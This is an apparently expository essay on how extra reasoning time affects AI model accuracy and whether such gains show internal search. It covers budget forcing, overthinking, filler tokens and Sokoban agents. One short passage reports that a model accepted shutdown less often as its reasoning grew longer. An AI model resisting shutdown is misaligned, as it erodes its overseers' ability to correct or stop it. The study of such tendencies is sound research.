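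Muennighoff and colleagues used *budget forcing* to control how long a model reasons. When the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, the program removes the marker and adds "Wait", so the model continues. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker early. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to finish. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

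### From o1 to current effort settings

In the o1 charts that Ord used, accuracy on AIME problems rises smoothly with the logarithm of thinking time, though OpenAI didn't explain how it varied that time. At the longest setting, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one answer each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, so repeated sampling could still improve accuracy even with very long chains of reasoning.

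The published method behind the s1 curve stops the model from ending its reasoning, up to six times per problem. This raised the model's AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30, after which the curve was flat. Forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

Adding a word when forcing the model to continue also seems to matter. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, forcing it to continue twice raised the score from 57.6% to 59.6% with each of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", but lowered it to 55.1% with no added word. These changes amount to only four or five questions.

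Newer models' scores also typically level off as thinking time increases, as ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which connects each model's scores at different reasoning levels. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar games, where it has to find out what to do by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six effort levels and the cost of each evaluation. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, the programs that connect it to the games. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

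| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, scores improve a great deal as reasoning effort increases from the low setting upwards, but the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. In the other harness, scores drop slightly from the high setting to max, but they are so close to 100% that the drop could be chance.

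The effort level is also a poor measure of compute in this test. In the Standard harness, the max setting cost about half as much as using no reasoning, presumably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. Plotted against cost instead of effort, scores would mostly fall as cost rose.

Keeping earlier reasoning available made a bigger difference than the effort setting. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its score, and the model thought less before each action.

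The highest setting may also add little in office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.9 at medium effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and that its best score was 53.6.

Comparisons between models are even weaker evidence of how length affects accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort wrote about 15,000 tokens per task, fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort, but scored higher. The models differ in their training, so this result doesn't show that Claude would improve by writing less.

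### Longer answers and longer thinking

Reasoning for longer can make a model more accurate on a given problem even when its longer answers are right less often than its shorter ones. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and usually writes more on the hard ones. Longer working raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy problems and from 20% to 40% on the hard ones, but most of its long answers are to hard problems, where it is less accurate.

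| | Short working | Right | Long working | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 80 | 72 | 20 | 19 |
| Hard problems | 20 | 4 | 80 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 100 | 51 |

Overall, long answers are right 51% of the time and short answers 76%, even though longer working improves accuracy on both kinds of problem. Shortening the model's answers on the basis of the bottom row alone would therefore lower its accuracy.

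Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully solve this. Suppose half of a model's attempts at one problem start well, finish after 1,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half start with a mistake, take 4,000 tokens and are right 50% of the time. If we stopped the longer attempts at 1,000 tokens, only 10% would be right. The long answers are again less accurate than the short ones, even though the extra 3,000 tokens raised their accuracy from 10% to 50%.

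Besides forcing s1 to continue reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled its answers until one came in under a length limit. With the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, although forced continuation had raised accuracy on the same 30 problems. In one problem they inspected, the model took the right approach from the start in the short answer but backtracked repeatedly in the longer one. They suspect that in long answers the model has often made an early mistake and then questioned itself.

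Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, partly separated reasoning length from problem difficulty. They divided AIME and GPQA problems into easy and hard halves and kept only problems for which a model had produced both short and long reasoning. The table shows accuracy for three of their eight models.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
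|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easy problems, short answers were correct more often than long ones in all eight models. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right twice as often when it wrote at length, while R1 was right less often when it did so. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, since the reinforcement learning method used for R1 has a known bias related to length. The easy and hard halves each still contain problems of very different difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

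### Tasks where more reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, an effect called *inverse scaling*. In the controlled tests, they prompted the model to use a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural tests, they had the model answer each question five times without specifying a length, then sorted the answers by length.

In one trivially easy task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on that task, although its accuracy was lower overall.

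Claude's accuracy also dropped in the controlled version, where the prompt set the length, so longer reasoning did make it worse. The largest drop was DeepSeek-R1's, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest with five distracting statements, but it occurred only in the natural version. This drop is harder to interpret, because R1 may have written more when the statements had already misled it.

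Logic puzzles show a similar difference. When the researchers sorted answers by the length of the reasoning, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate when they reasoned for longer. When the prompt set the length, Claude's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the length increased, while o3's results were mostly too noisy to show a trend.

In the fruit task, Gema and colleagues found that models' reasoning included the simple answer partway through and then returned to the irrelevant details. Some other failures began when a question resembled a famous puzzle. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models' reasoning typically likened this to the birthday paradox and applied that puzzle's complicated solution. The o3 model did better when extra distracting statements made the puzzle harder to recognise. Long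 reasoning can therefore consist of carrying out a familiar method without considering alternatives.

In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, it relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

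Longer reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1.

These tasks were designed to bring out failures, and standard arithmetic tests showed no such drop. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies the natural method to tasks closer to ordinary use. Without distracting text, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When distracting text chosen to mislead was added, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark. But sorting answers by length can't show how much the length itself affected accuracy.

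### Right answers that turn wrong

A model that keeps reasoning may correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose each further round of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy after it is

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)\,c$$

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches c/(c + d). With c = 0.10 and d = 0.05, a model that starts at 40% reaches 44% after one round and eventually levels off at 67%. At that level, about 3% of all answers still turn from right to wrong in every round, but an equal number turn from wrong to right. Finding some answers that longer reasoning spoiled therefore doesn't show that it lowers accuracy overall.

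Now suppose the model has corrected the mistakes it can find, and c drops to 0.02. Accuracy then starts to fall toward a new limit of 29%, so its plot against length is an inverted U. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, describe this pattern in earlier experiments with forced continuation, where accuracy improved up to a "sweet spot", which differed between models and problems, and then became unstable.

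In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes within single chains of reasoning. They stopped the reasoning before the first step and again after every step, each time making the model answer at once. If the model was right at some point and also right at the end, they call the remaining steps *verbose* overthinking, which wastes compute but does no harm. If it was right at some point but wrong at the end, they call this *harmful* overthinking. The table shows their results for two language models.

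| Model and test | No working | Full working | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The difference between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking. On 22% of GPQA questions, Qwen3 reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was still 19 points higher with full reasoning than with none, so the reasoning corrected more answers than it made wrong.

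The last column assumes a perfect checker, as coverage in repeated sampling does, so no user could get that score. It may also include lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%), which pure luck wouldn't explain. But a model could still waver between a few plausible answers without ever settling on the right one.

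Another rule, which doesn't need the answer key, stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for two steps. In the tests with images, it reduced the average length of reasoning from 17.2 steps to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. Most of the steps were unnecessary, but the later ones corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong.

About a hundred steps after a model first reached the right answer, the chance that it was still right had fallen to about 20%. Models that continue for that long are probably the ones having difficulty, which makes the drop less alarming.

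In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to test two models at 32 lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. They report that on 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. With one answer per problem, however, a fall of 0.9 points is less than one problem. Their counts of spoiled answers are also inconsistent. They give 31 from 1,000 tokens onwards and 79 from 12,000 onwards, although the first count should include the second. Accuracy may indeed rise and then fall as reasoning gets longer, but these figures are too unreliable to show where it peaks.

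### Rows of dots

A model that has to answer immediately loses both the content of its written reasoning and the computation that comes with writing it, because the network runs once for every token. To separate these effects, researchers replace the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, which provide the extra runs without the content.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a large Anthropic model dots in place of written reasoning and found that the dots did not improve its accuracy. In that model, the benefit of written reasoning seems to have come from its content.

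Training can enable a language model to benefit from writing dots before its answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to say whether a list contains three numbers whose sum ends in zero. For the list 7, 2, 5, 1, the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. With dots before its answer, the model solved lists that it couldn't solve when answering immediately.

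The model learned this only when its training also included examples of written reasoning whose steps could be done independently of each other. Dots let a model do many small calculations in parallel, but they can't replace a long sequence in which each step depends on the last, because a model can't write an intermediate result in a dot and read it back later.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a special pause token. Pausing before the answer raised its score by 18 points on a reading test but by only 1 point on school mathematics problems. Greenblatt (2025) found that some recent general-purpose models solve slightly more mathematics problems without written working if the prompt contains filler, even though they were apparently not trained to use it. These gains in mathematics are far smaller than the 33 points that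 Qwen3 gained from written working on AIME, so most of the benefit of written working on such problems probably depends on its content.

A gain in accuracy from writing dots shows that extra computation can help without any written attempts. The network may still make attempts in its activations while it writes the dots, for example by testing combinations when it checks a list for three numbers that add up to zero. It may also use the extra runs for ordinary arithmetic or to look up a fact.

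### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Even when the content of the written reasoning matters on average, a particular answer may not depend on it. Suppose a model must find a whole number x such that x² + x = 20. It writes that 3 gives 12, which is too small, and that 4 gives 20, and answers 4. An experimenter could change the first line to say that 3 gives 20 and have the model continue. If it now answers 3, the answer depended on the written result. If it still answers 4, it either corrected for the error or never relied on that line.

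Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes in this way and also cut the reasoning short. The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

Newer results from Caldarella and colleagues also show that the gain from written working varies. VL-Rethinker, a model that answers questions about images, scored 77.2% on a multiple-choice test without working and 79.2% with it. Another model, R1-VL, doubled its score on mathematics problems with diagrams, from 26.2% without working to 52.8% with it. Models often had the right answer before writing anything but still wrote many steps. In those cases, the model can't have first found its answer through the working, even if it tried several options along the way.

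Access to too many earlier attempts may even reduce a model's accuracy. Metel and colleagues repeatedly forced two small versions of R1 to reconsider their answers, but gave them access only to the question, their first attempt and the shortest later attempt. Accuracy was higher and more stable than when the models had access to everything they had written. The models evidently didn't need direct access to most of the earlier attempts. Some information from those attempts could still have survived, because the network calculated its stored record of each attempt while it had access to others.

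### Attempts and rejections in a transcript

The line "3 gives 12, which is too small" contains a candidate, its outcome and a verdict. If changing such a line changes the answer, the model is, in a fairly plain sense, trying out options before it answers, though it does so in the text it writes, like a person doing sums on paper. The network could still produce every line of the working without comparing alternatives internally between one word and the next.

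A model may reject an answer in its text without having found a fault. With budget forcing, the program adds "Wait" whether the answer is right or wrong, and the word prompts the model to look for a mistake. In the raspberry example, the answer was wrong. Harmful overthinking includes cases where the first answer was right, such as one in which a model counts the missing bricks in a picture correctly, then misreads the picture and changes its answer from 6 to 5.

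More visible trial and error is not a sign of better reasoning either. In the logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest working that models produced when no length was set. In the shortest, the models moved directly from one clue to the next. In the longest, they often tested every possible arrangement and doubted earlier deductions, and their answers were less accurate on average. The testing may have been a response to difficulty rather than its cause, but a transcript can still contain many attempts when the gain curve is falling.

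Outside researchers often can't inspect the attempts. OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw reasoning from users and show them a summary written by the model instead. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the Provider Adapter harness preserved reasoning between requests in an opaque form, so ARC Prize could measure how much the reasoning helped but couldn't read it.

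## Whether a gain from more thinking shows inner trial

Nearly all the systems compared so far do better when they compute for longer on a problem, but they use the extra computation in very different ways.

| System | What was added | Did performance rise? | Where the rise ended | What is known of the inner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex agents | Nodes in a tree search | Yes | At perfect play or the largest search tested | Tree search, built in by programmers |
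| Chess engines | Searches per move | Yes | Still rising slowly at 100,000 | Tree search, built in by programmers |
| MuZero | A larger tree search than in training | Slightly on two tasks, not overall | Near the size used in training | Tree search in a learned model |
| Thinker (Sokoban) | Imaginary moves | Yes | About 10 steps per move | Trials in a learned model, open to inspection |
| DRC (Sokoban) | Idle steps before the first move | Yes, by about 5% | After a few steps, with a slight drop beyond 16 | A plan that grows, with competing routes |
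| Plain LSTM (Sokoban) | Idle steps before the first move | No | – | Unknown |
| Maze networks | Iterations | Yes | After up to thousands of iterations | Behaves almost exactly like dead-end filling |
| Leela's policy network | Nothing can be added | – | – | Represents its own next move but one |
| Language models, many answers | Samples | Yes, if something can pick out the right one | With a vote, after about a hundred | Separate answers, none of which draws on the others |
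| Language models, long reasoning | Written steps | Often | Differs by model and question | Attempts in the text, little known about the network |

The engines and Thinker try out options because their designers built them to. The maze networks apparently don't compare routes, but their gain from extra computation is among the largest in the table.

### From a gain to a conclusion

Someone who takes such a gain as a sign of inner trial is relying on an argument like this:

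1. The system does better when it gets more computation on the same input.
2. A system that only retrieved stored responses would not.
3. Inner trial is the best explanation of a gain that retrieval can't explain.
4. So the system tries out options internally before it acts.

The input has to stay the same because a system that received new information while waiting could improve without further thought. In the Sokoban tests, the agent receives the same picture of the board at every idle step, so the first premise holds.

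Guez and colleagues say that an effective planner should make good use of extra time, and they show that their agent does. They don't draw the argument's conclusion. Something could make good use of extra time without being a planner, so the argument also needs the second and third premises.

The second premise is strongest against a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. The list would be far too long to write, but Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

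He uses it to defend *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine has this disposition, but the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

Once Block's machine has found the line, extra time won't improve its answer. Likewise, six idle steps wouldn't help a network that had memorised a move for every position. The gain in Sokoban is therefore evidence against memorised moves, although the agent's success on new levels had already made memorisation unlikely.

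A more elaborate table could get around this. Its programmers could list several answers to each remark, one for each amount of time allowed, and make the answers for short times worse. The machine would then have an ordinary gain curve while still only looking up answers. Block's thesis covers this case because it concerns systems that match in everything they do and would do in other circumstances. Training is very unlikely to produce such a table in a network with 1.3 million parameters, so the second premise is safe enough in practice, but a gain still doesn't prove inner trial.

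*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test might reveal that lack, but it wouldn't follow that checking for a gain from extra time is such a test.

### Five other explanations

The third premise is much weaker. Inner trial has to explain the gain better than every other process that improves with time, and a lookup table is the easiest alternative to rule out. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) sets out a formal model of thinking that contains no forward prediction or search and treats thinking as an action that the agent's policy can select. At least five other processes could produce a gain, and each fits one or more of the cases in the table.

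One is iterative refinement. To find the square root of 2, start with any guess x and replace it with

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x+\frac{2}{x}\right)$$

Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places. Every round improves the answer, so a calculator that stops early gives a worse one. But the calculator applies the same formula each time and never has two candidates to choose between. The maze networks improve in a similar way, if they work by filling in dead ends.

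Averaging over samples also produces a gain. If people's guesses at a parcel's weight are typically off by 8 kg, and their errors are independent, the average of 64 guesses will typically be off by about 1 kg, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. This gain doesn't require anyone to think harder, and a vote among a language model's answers works on the same principle.

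Repeated sampling comes closer to trial when a checker, rather than a vote, selects the answer. For example, a model can propose programs and a test suite can reject the bad ones. But the trial then involves both the model and the test suite, so the gain doesn't show that the model compares anything before it gives a single answer. Averaging is an unlikely explanation for the Sokoban agent's gain from idle steps, because its network makes the same calculation whenever it has the same memory and input, so those steps add no new random errors to average out.

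The system may also gain from more thinking because it needs more steps in sequence, which researchers call serial depth. Suppose a program can look up one entry per step in a staff directory, and we ask it for the manager of the manager of Ana's manager. It needs three steps to find the answer. The program only retrieves stored facts, yet it does better when allowed more steps. So the second premise holds only for systems that retrieve a response in a single step.

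The prefix-sum networks are a clear case, since information takes time to travel along the string. In Sokoban, the network passes through nine layers per step, so six idle steps add 54 more. Guez and colleagues also compared two networks with nine successive layers, both trained on medium levels. The usual network, which runs three layers three times, solved 91.5%, while a network with nine different layers, each run once, solved 94%. Good play therefore did not require repeating the same procedure. The nine-layer network may have done better because it has more parameters.

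The extra time may also help by delaying an act that can't be undone. A cook who waits for a meat thermometer's reading to settle avoids taking the roast out too early, but the wait doesn't involve trying out alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues think an explanation of this kind is probably right for the Sokoban agent, which otherwise tends to push a box before it has finished its plan.

Delay explains why more computation solves more levels and why the gain stops after a few steps. But it can't be the whole explanation, because waiting helps only if something improves in the meantime. That could be a comparison of routes or a single route still being built.

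Finally, more computation may help only because it brings a system closer to the amount it used in training. The accuracy of looped language models, for example, can drop when they run for more loops than in training. A test that started with too few loops and stopped at the trained number would show a steady gain.

The Sokoban agent could have a milder form of the same problem. If its memory starts each level blank, the first step is unusual, because earlier steps had already filled the memory during most of its training. Idle steps might help by filling it. One could test this by letting the agent idle on one level, then switching to another before its first move. If the gain remained after the switch, it couldn't depend on a plan for the second level. However, the gain appeared in training along with readable plans, and those plans improve during the idle steps, so an unusual memory is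 unlikely to be the main cause.

None of these explanations covers every case. The maze networks kept improving at nearly 700 times their training length, which rules out a return to training conditions, and they have no irreversible action to delay. But every gain in a system that wasn't built to search has at least one plausible explanation other than inner trial, so the gain alone doesn't show that inner trial occurred. In the Sokoban agent, refinement, serial depth and delay could all contribute.

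For language models, a defender of the argument can point to attempts in the text they produce. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to think at length with comparison models from the same seven families. Depending on the benchmark, hypothesis testing appeared in 22–52% of the thinking models' responses and 4–18% of the comparison models' responses. For self-correction, the ranges were 21–55% and 3–15%. Planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the benchmarks, at 84–92%.

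Training a model to think makes trial and error much more common in its text. But on most of the benchmarks, perhaps all but one, most responses contained no hypothesis testing. If hypothesis testing were the main source of the benefit, we might expect to see more of it, unless many of the questions were too easy to need it.

### Look-ahead without a gain

The lack of a gain from more thinking doesn't rule out inner trial either. Leela's policy network and the large Sokoban network without memory both represent future moves, but they can't use extra time, so the test can't be applied to them.

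Some systems can use extra thinking time and still gain nothing, as MuZero's larger searches showed on most tasks. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* notes that planning at decision time is most effective when an agent's policy or value estimates are poor and its model of the environment is accurate. As training improves the policy, planning has less to correct.

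In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had 30 people play a game like noughts and crosses against a computer. Players needed four in a row to win on a 4-by-9 board and had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The researchers estimated how far ahead each person planned by fitting a search model to their moves.

People planned further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play better. Their playing strength fell slightly, though the drop could easily be chance. In the fitted model, players with the longest time limit overlooked patterns on the board more often, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. Both this explanation and the estimate of planning depth depend on the model being right. But most of us would accept that people think ahead in such a game, and a test based only on results would have shown no sign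 of it here.

### The strength of the evidence in numbers

We can express the weakness of the argument with Bayes' theorem. Let T mean that a system uses inner trial and G that it gains from extra computation. Then

$$P(T\mid G)=\frac{P(G\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(G\mid T)\,P(T)+P(G\mid \text{not }T)\,P(\text{not }T)}$$

All the probabilities below are stipulated to show how the reasoning works, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that before any test we give a system a 30% chance of using inner trial. We think that a system with inner trial would gain from extra computation 90% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time, because of all the other processes that improve with time. After seeing a gain, the probability of inner trial is

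$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.6\times 0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.69}\approx 0.39$$

The table compares this with other evidence, always starting from 0.3.

| Evidence | Probability with inner trial | Probability without it | Inner trial after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain, if lookup were almost the only rival | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| A gain, with all the rivals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| No gain | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
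| A sharper sign | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

As the first row shows, someone who considers lookup tables the only alternative to inner trial will find a gain very convincing. Including the other explanations accounts for the whole drop from 0.89 to 0.39. The sharper sign is stronger evidence than an ordinary gain, even though systems with inner trial show it less often, because systems without inner trial rarely show it.

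The apparently strong result in the "no gain" row depends on the assumption that inner trial nearly always produces a gain, which is doubtful given the cases of look-ahead without a gain. If a system with inner trial had only an even chance of gaining, finding no gain would slightly raise the probability of inner trial, from 0.30 to 0.35. When researchers can't give a system extra time, as with Leela's policy network, the test provides no evidence either way.

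Testing more problems of the same kind can confirm that the gain is real, but it adds little evidence about its cause. A network that fills in dead ends will gain on the next thousand mazes for the same reason as on the first, so its gains aren't independent evidence. If they were, five of them would raise the probability of inner trial to about 0.77.

Counting rows in the table of cases would also be a poor way to estimate the 60%, because researchers choose systems that seem promising, and a paper about extra computation is more likely to be published if the computation helped. The table shows that gains can occur without inner trial, but not how common such gains are.

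### One agent under several definitions

Even if we knew everything about a system's inner workings, we might disagree about whether it plans. Three groups of researchers have studied the same kind of Sokoban agent, and each used a different standard for planning.

Guez and colleagues define planning by its effects. An agent plans if it copes with new layouts, learns from relatively little data and makes good use of extra time. We can apply this definition equally to people, animals and machines, without examining their internal workings or favouring a mechanism merely because it resembles our own.

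Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans but process information differently, for example by translating every sentence into an artificial language before reasoning from it. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism excludes some mechanisms, such as his lookup table, without requiring the human one. By the same reasoning, a network that solves mazes by filling in dead ends might be planning, though not in the way humans do.

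Two systems can behave alike on one set of problems and differently on another. The maze network meets at least two of the three conditions, yet it fails when a maze contains a loop. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has a good reason to ask about the mechanism, since knowing it can let them predict where the system will fail.

Bush and colleagues set a standard based on what happens inside the agent, which must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by the plans when it acts. They accept predictions made by any method and don't require an explicit model of the environment, because agents like the DRC lack one by definition.

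This standard excludes Block's table and unthinking habit without requiring a tree search. Researchers can also test each condition with a different experiment. However, the standard is unclear about how many plans the agent needs. An agent seems to qualify if it drafts one plan, predicts that the plan will fail and repairs it.

Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search, in which the system must choose between competing plans by their value. This comes closest to what people usually mean by trying things out in their heads. Taufeeque and colleagues are interested in networks that pursue goals through internal reasoning, since such a network might learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. To find out whether it has, researchers need to know what makes one plan beat another inside the network, and a definition that ignores comparison wouldn't lead them to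 examine this.

The verdict on the Sokoban agent changes from one definition to the next.

| Standard | Does the Sokoban agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Foresight in behaviour (Guez and colleagues) | Yes |
| Plans formed, evaluated and acted on (Bush and colleagues) | Probably, though the evidence for evaluation consists of examples |
| Competing plans compared by value (Taufeeque and colleagues), on the evidence of 2024 | Apparently not |
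| The same standard, with the later circuit analysis | Yes, if the strength of a route counts as its value |
| A stricter standard, where the best predicted outcome must win | No |

The third and fourth rows concern the same trained network, which gained 4.7% from six idle steps. The verdict changed when *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the competing routes in the network's weights, but the gain stayed the same.

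The last row is negative because when two equally good routes compete, small differences in the weights decide which one the agent takes. In the level Taufeeque and colleagues examined, the signal for "down" maintained itself slightly better than the signal for "right", so the agent went down. It's hard to describe that as a judgement about which route would turn out better.

The stricter standard may be too demanding, though. A person choosing between two equally good ways home may also take the one that comes to mind first, and that wouldn't show that she can't compare routes. The better evidence against strict comparison in the Sokoban agent is that it will take a longer route if that route connects first.

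### Sharper behavioural tests

Researchers can't always look inside a system, so they would benefit from behavioural tests that processes other than inner trial are less likely to pass. They could check whether the time a system needs depends on the number of alternatives or on the length of the solution.

Suppose two mazes have the same 12-square solution, but one has 2 side branches and the other has 20. Every branch is a plain corridor four squares deep. Dead-end filling takes four rounds in both mazes. A system that explored the branches one after another might have to visit 8 squares in the first maze and 80 in the second to rule them all out. If a third maze had 2 of these branches and a solution twice as long, a process that builds a route square by square would need longer, but dead-end filling would still take four rounds.

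If the useful amount of thinking time grew with the number of branches but hardly at all with the length of the route, neither refinement nor serial depth would easily explain it. Random guessing might, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more branches. A system that explored all the branches at once could also use inner trial without showing this effect, and the Sokoban agent does extend several routes at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues reported no correlation between the agent's thinking time and the effort of a conventional search. That result is therefore evidence against the agent trying routes one by one, but much weaker evidence against it trying them together.

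Another option is to use problems with a tempting first move. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game in which people draw a path through a grid to collect all the gems without crossing the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some problems but leads to a dead end in others, which require thinking between two and eight gems ahead. The experimenter knows in advance how much foresight each problem requires.

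We could give an artificial agent these problems and check whether extra time helps only where the nearest gem is a trap, and whether deeper traps take longer. If both were true, that would show that the extra time lets the agent overcome a short-sighted preference. This would be a better test than averaging over ordinary problems, some of which a short-sighted rule would also solve.

An agent might also avoid the trap by working backwards from the end, without considering the tempting move. Or it might have learned what traps look like. We could make this second explanation less likely by using pairs of problems that look almost the same, where a small change far from the starting point decides whether the tempting move is a mistake. An agent that got both versions right would have to take the distant detail into account, but it could do so without comparing two plans.

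Another test is to change the goal while the system is thinking. Bush and colleagues give related examples in which walls appear or disappear and the agent adapts its plan. This is good evidence that the agent isn't just carrying out a stored sequence, but it doesn't show inner trial, because the maze networks also recover when the goal moves.

We would learn more from how long the system takes after the change. Suppose an agent normally needs 10 steps to solve a problem from scratch. We let it think for 10 steps, then move the goal. If it needs 10 more steps, it has apparently kept nothing useful from its earlier work, as we'd expect if it had only been improving one route to the old goal. If it needs only 3 more, it must have kept something.

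The system could have kept routes it had already explored and could now score again, or general information about the layout that would help with almost any goal, such as which corridors lead nowhere. To separate the two, we could move the goal to a place that only a rejected route reaches. A system that remembered its rejected routes should then have an advantage over one that had erased them. But a system that tries out routes and forgets the ones it rejects would fail this test, so a negative result would not rule out inner trial.

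### Fitting a search model to behaviour

The most ambitious approach is to specify a search process and check whether it predicts what the system does. Van Opheusden and colleagues did this for human players of their four-in-a-row game, which has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

Their model gives each position a quick score by counting patterns of pieces, with a weight for each kind of pattern. It then builds a tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops moves with low scores. In one illustration, a move for Black first scores 2.3. The model then evaluates White's replies, one of which lowers the score to 0.3, and compares this with Black's other options to choose which line to extend next. To make human-like mistakes, the model adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern.

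The researchers fitted the model's settings to the moves of each of 40 players. The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves not used for fitting, far more than random choice would. The researchers also compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions with parts removed, and found that predicting people's choices well required the tree search.

They then used the model to predict things it hadn't been fitted to. They added a rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision, and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the resulting trees and the time players took. In a separate experiment with ten players, they tracked eye movements and found a correlation of 0.54 between the squares players looked at and the squares the model visited in its search.

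These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in thinking time. But they are valuable because a model fitted only to moves need not predict thinking time or attention correctly. A rival explanation would have to predict the moves, the pauses and the glances, whereas an explanation of a gain from extra time would not have to match all three.

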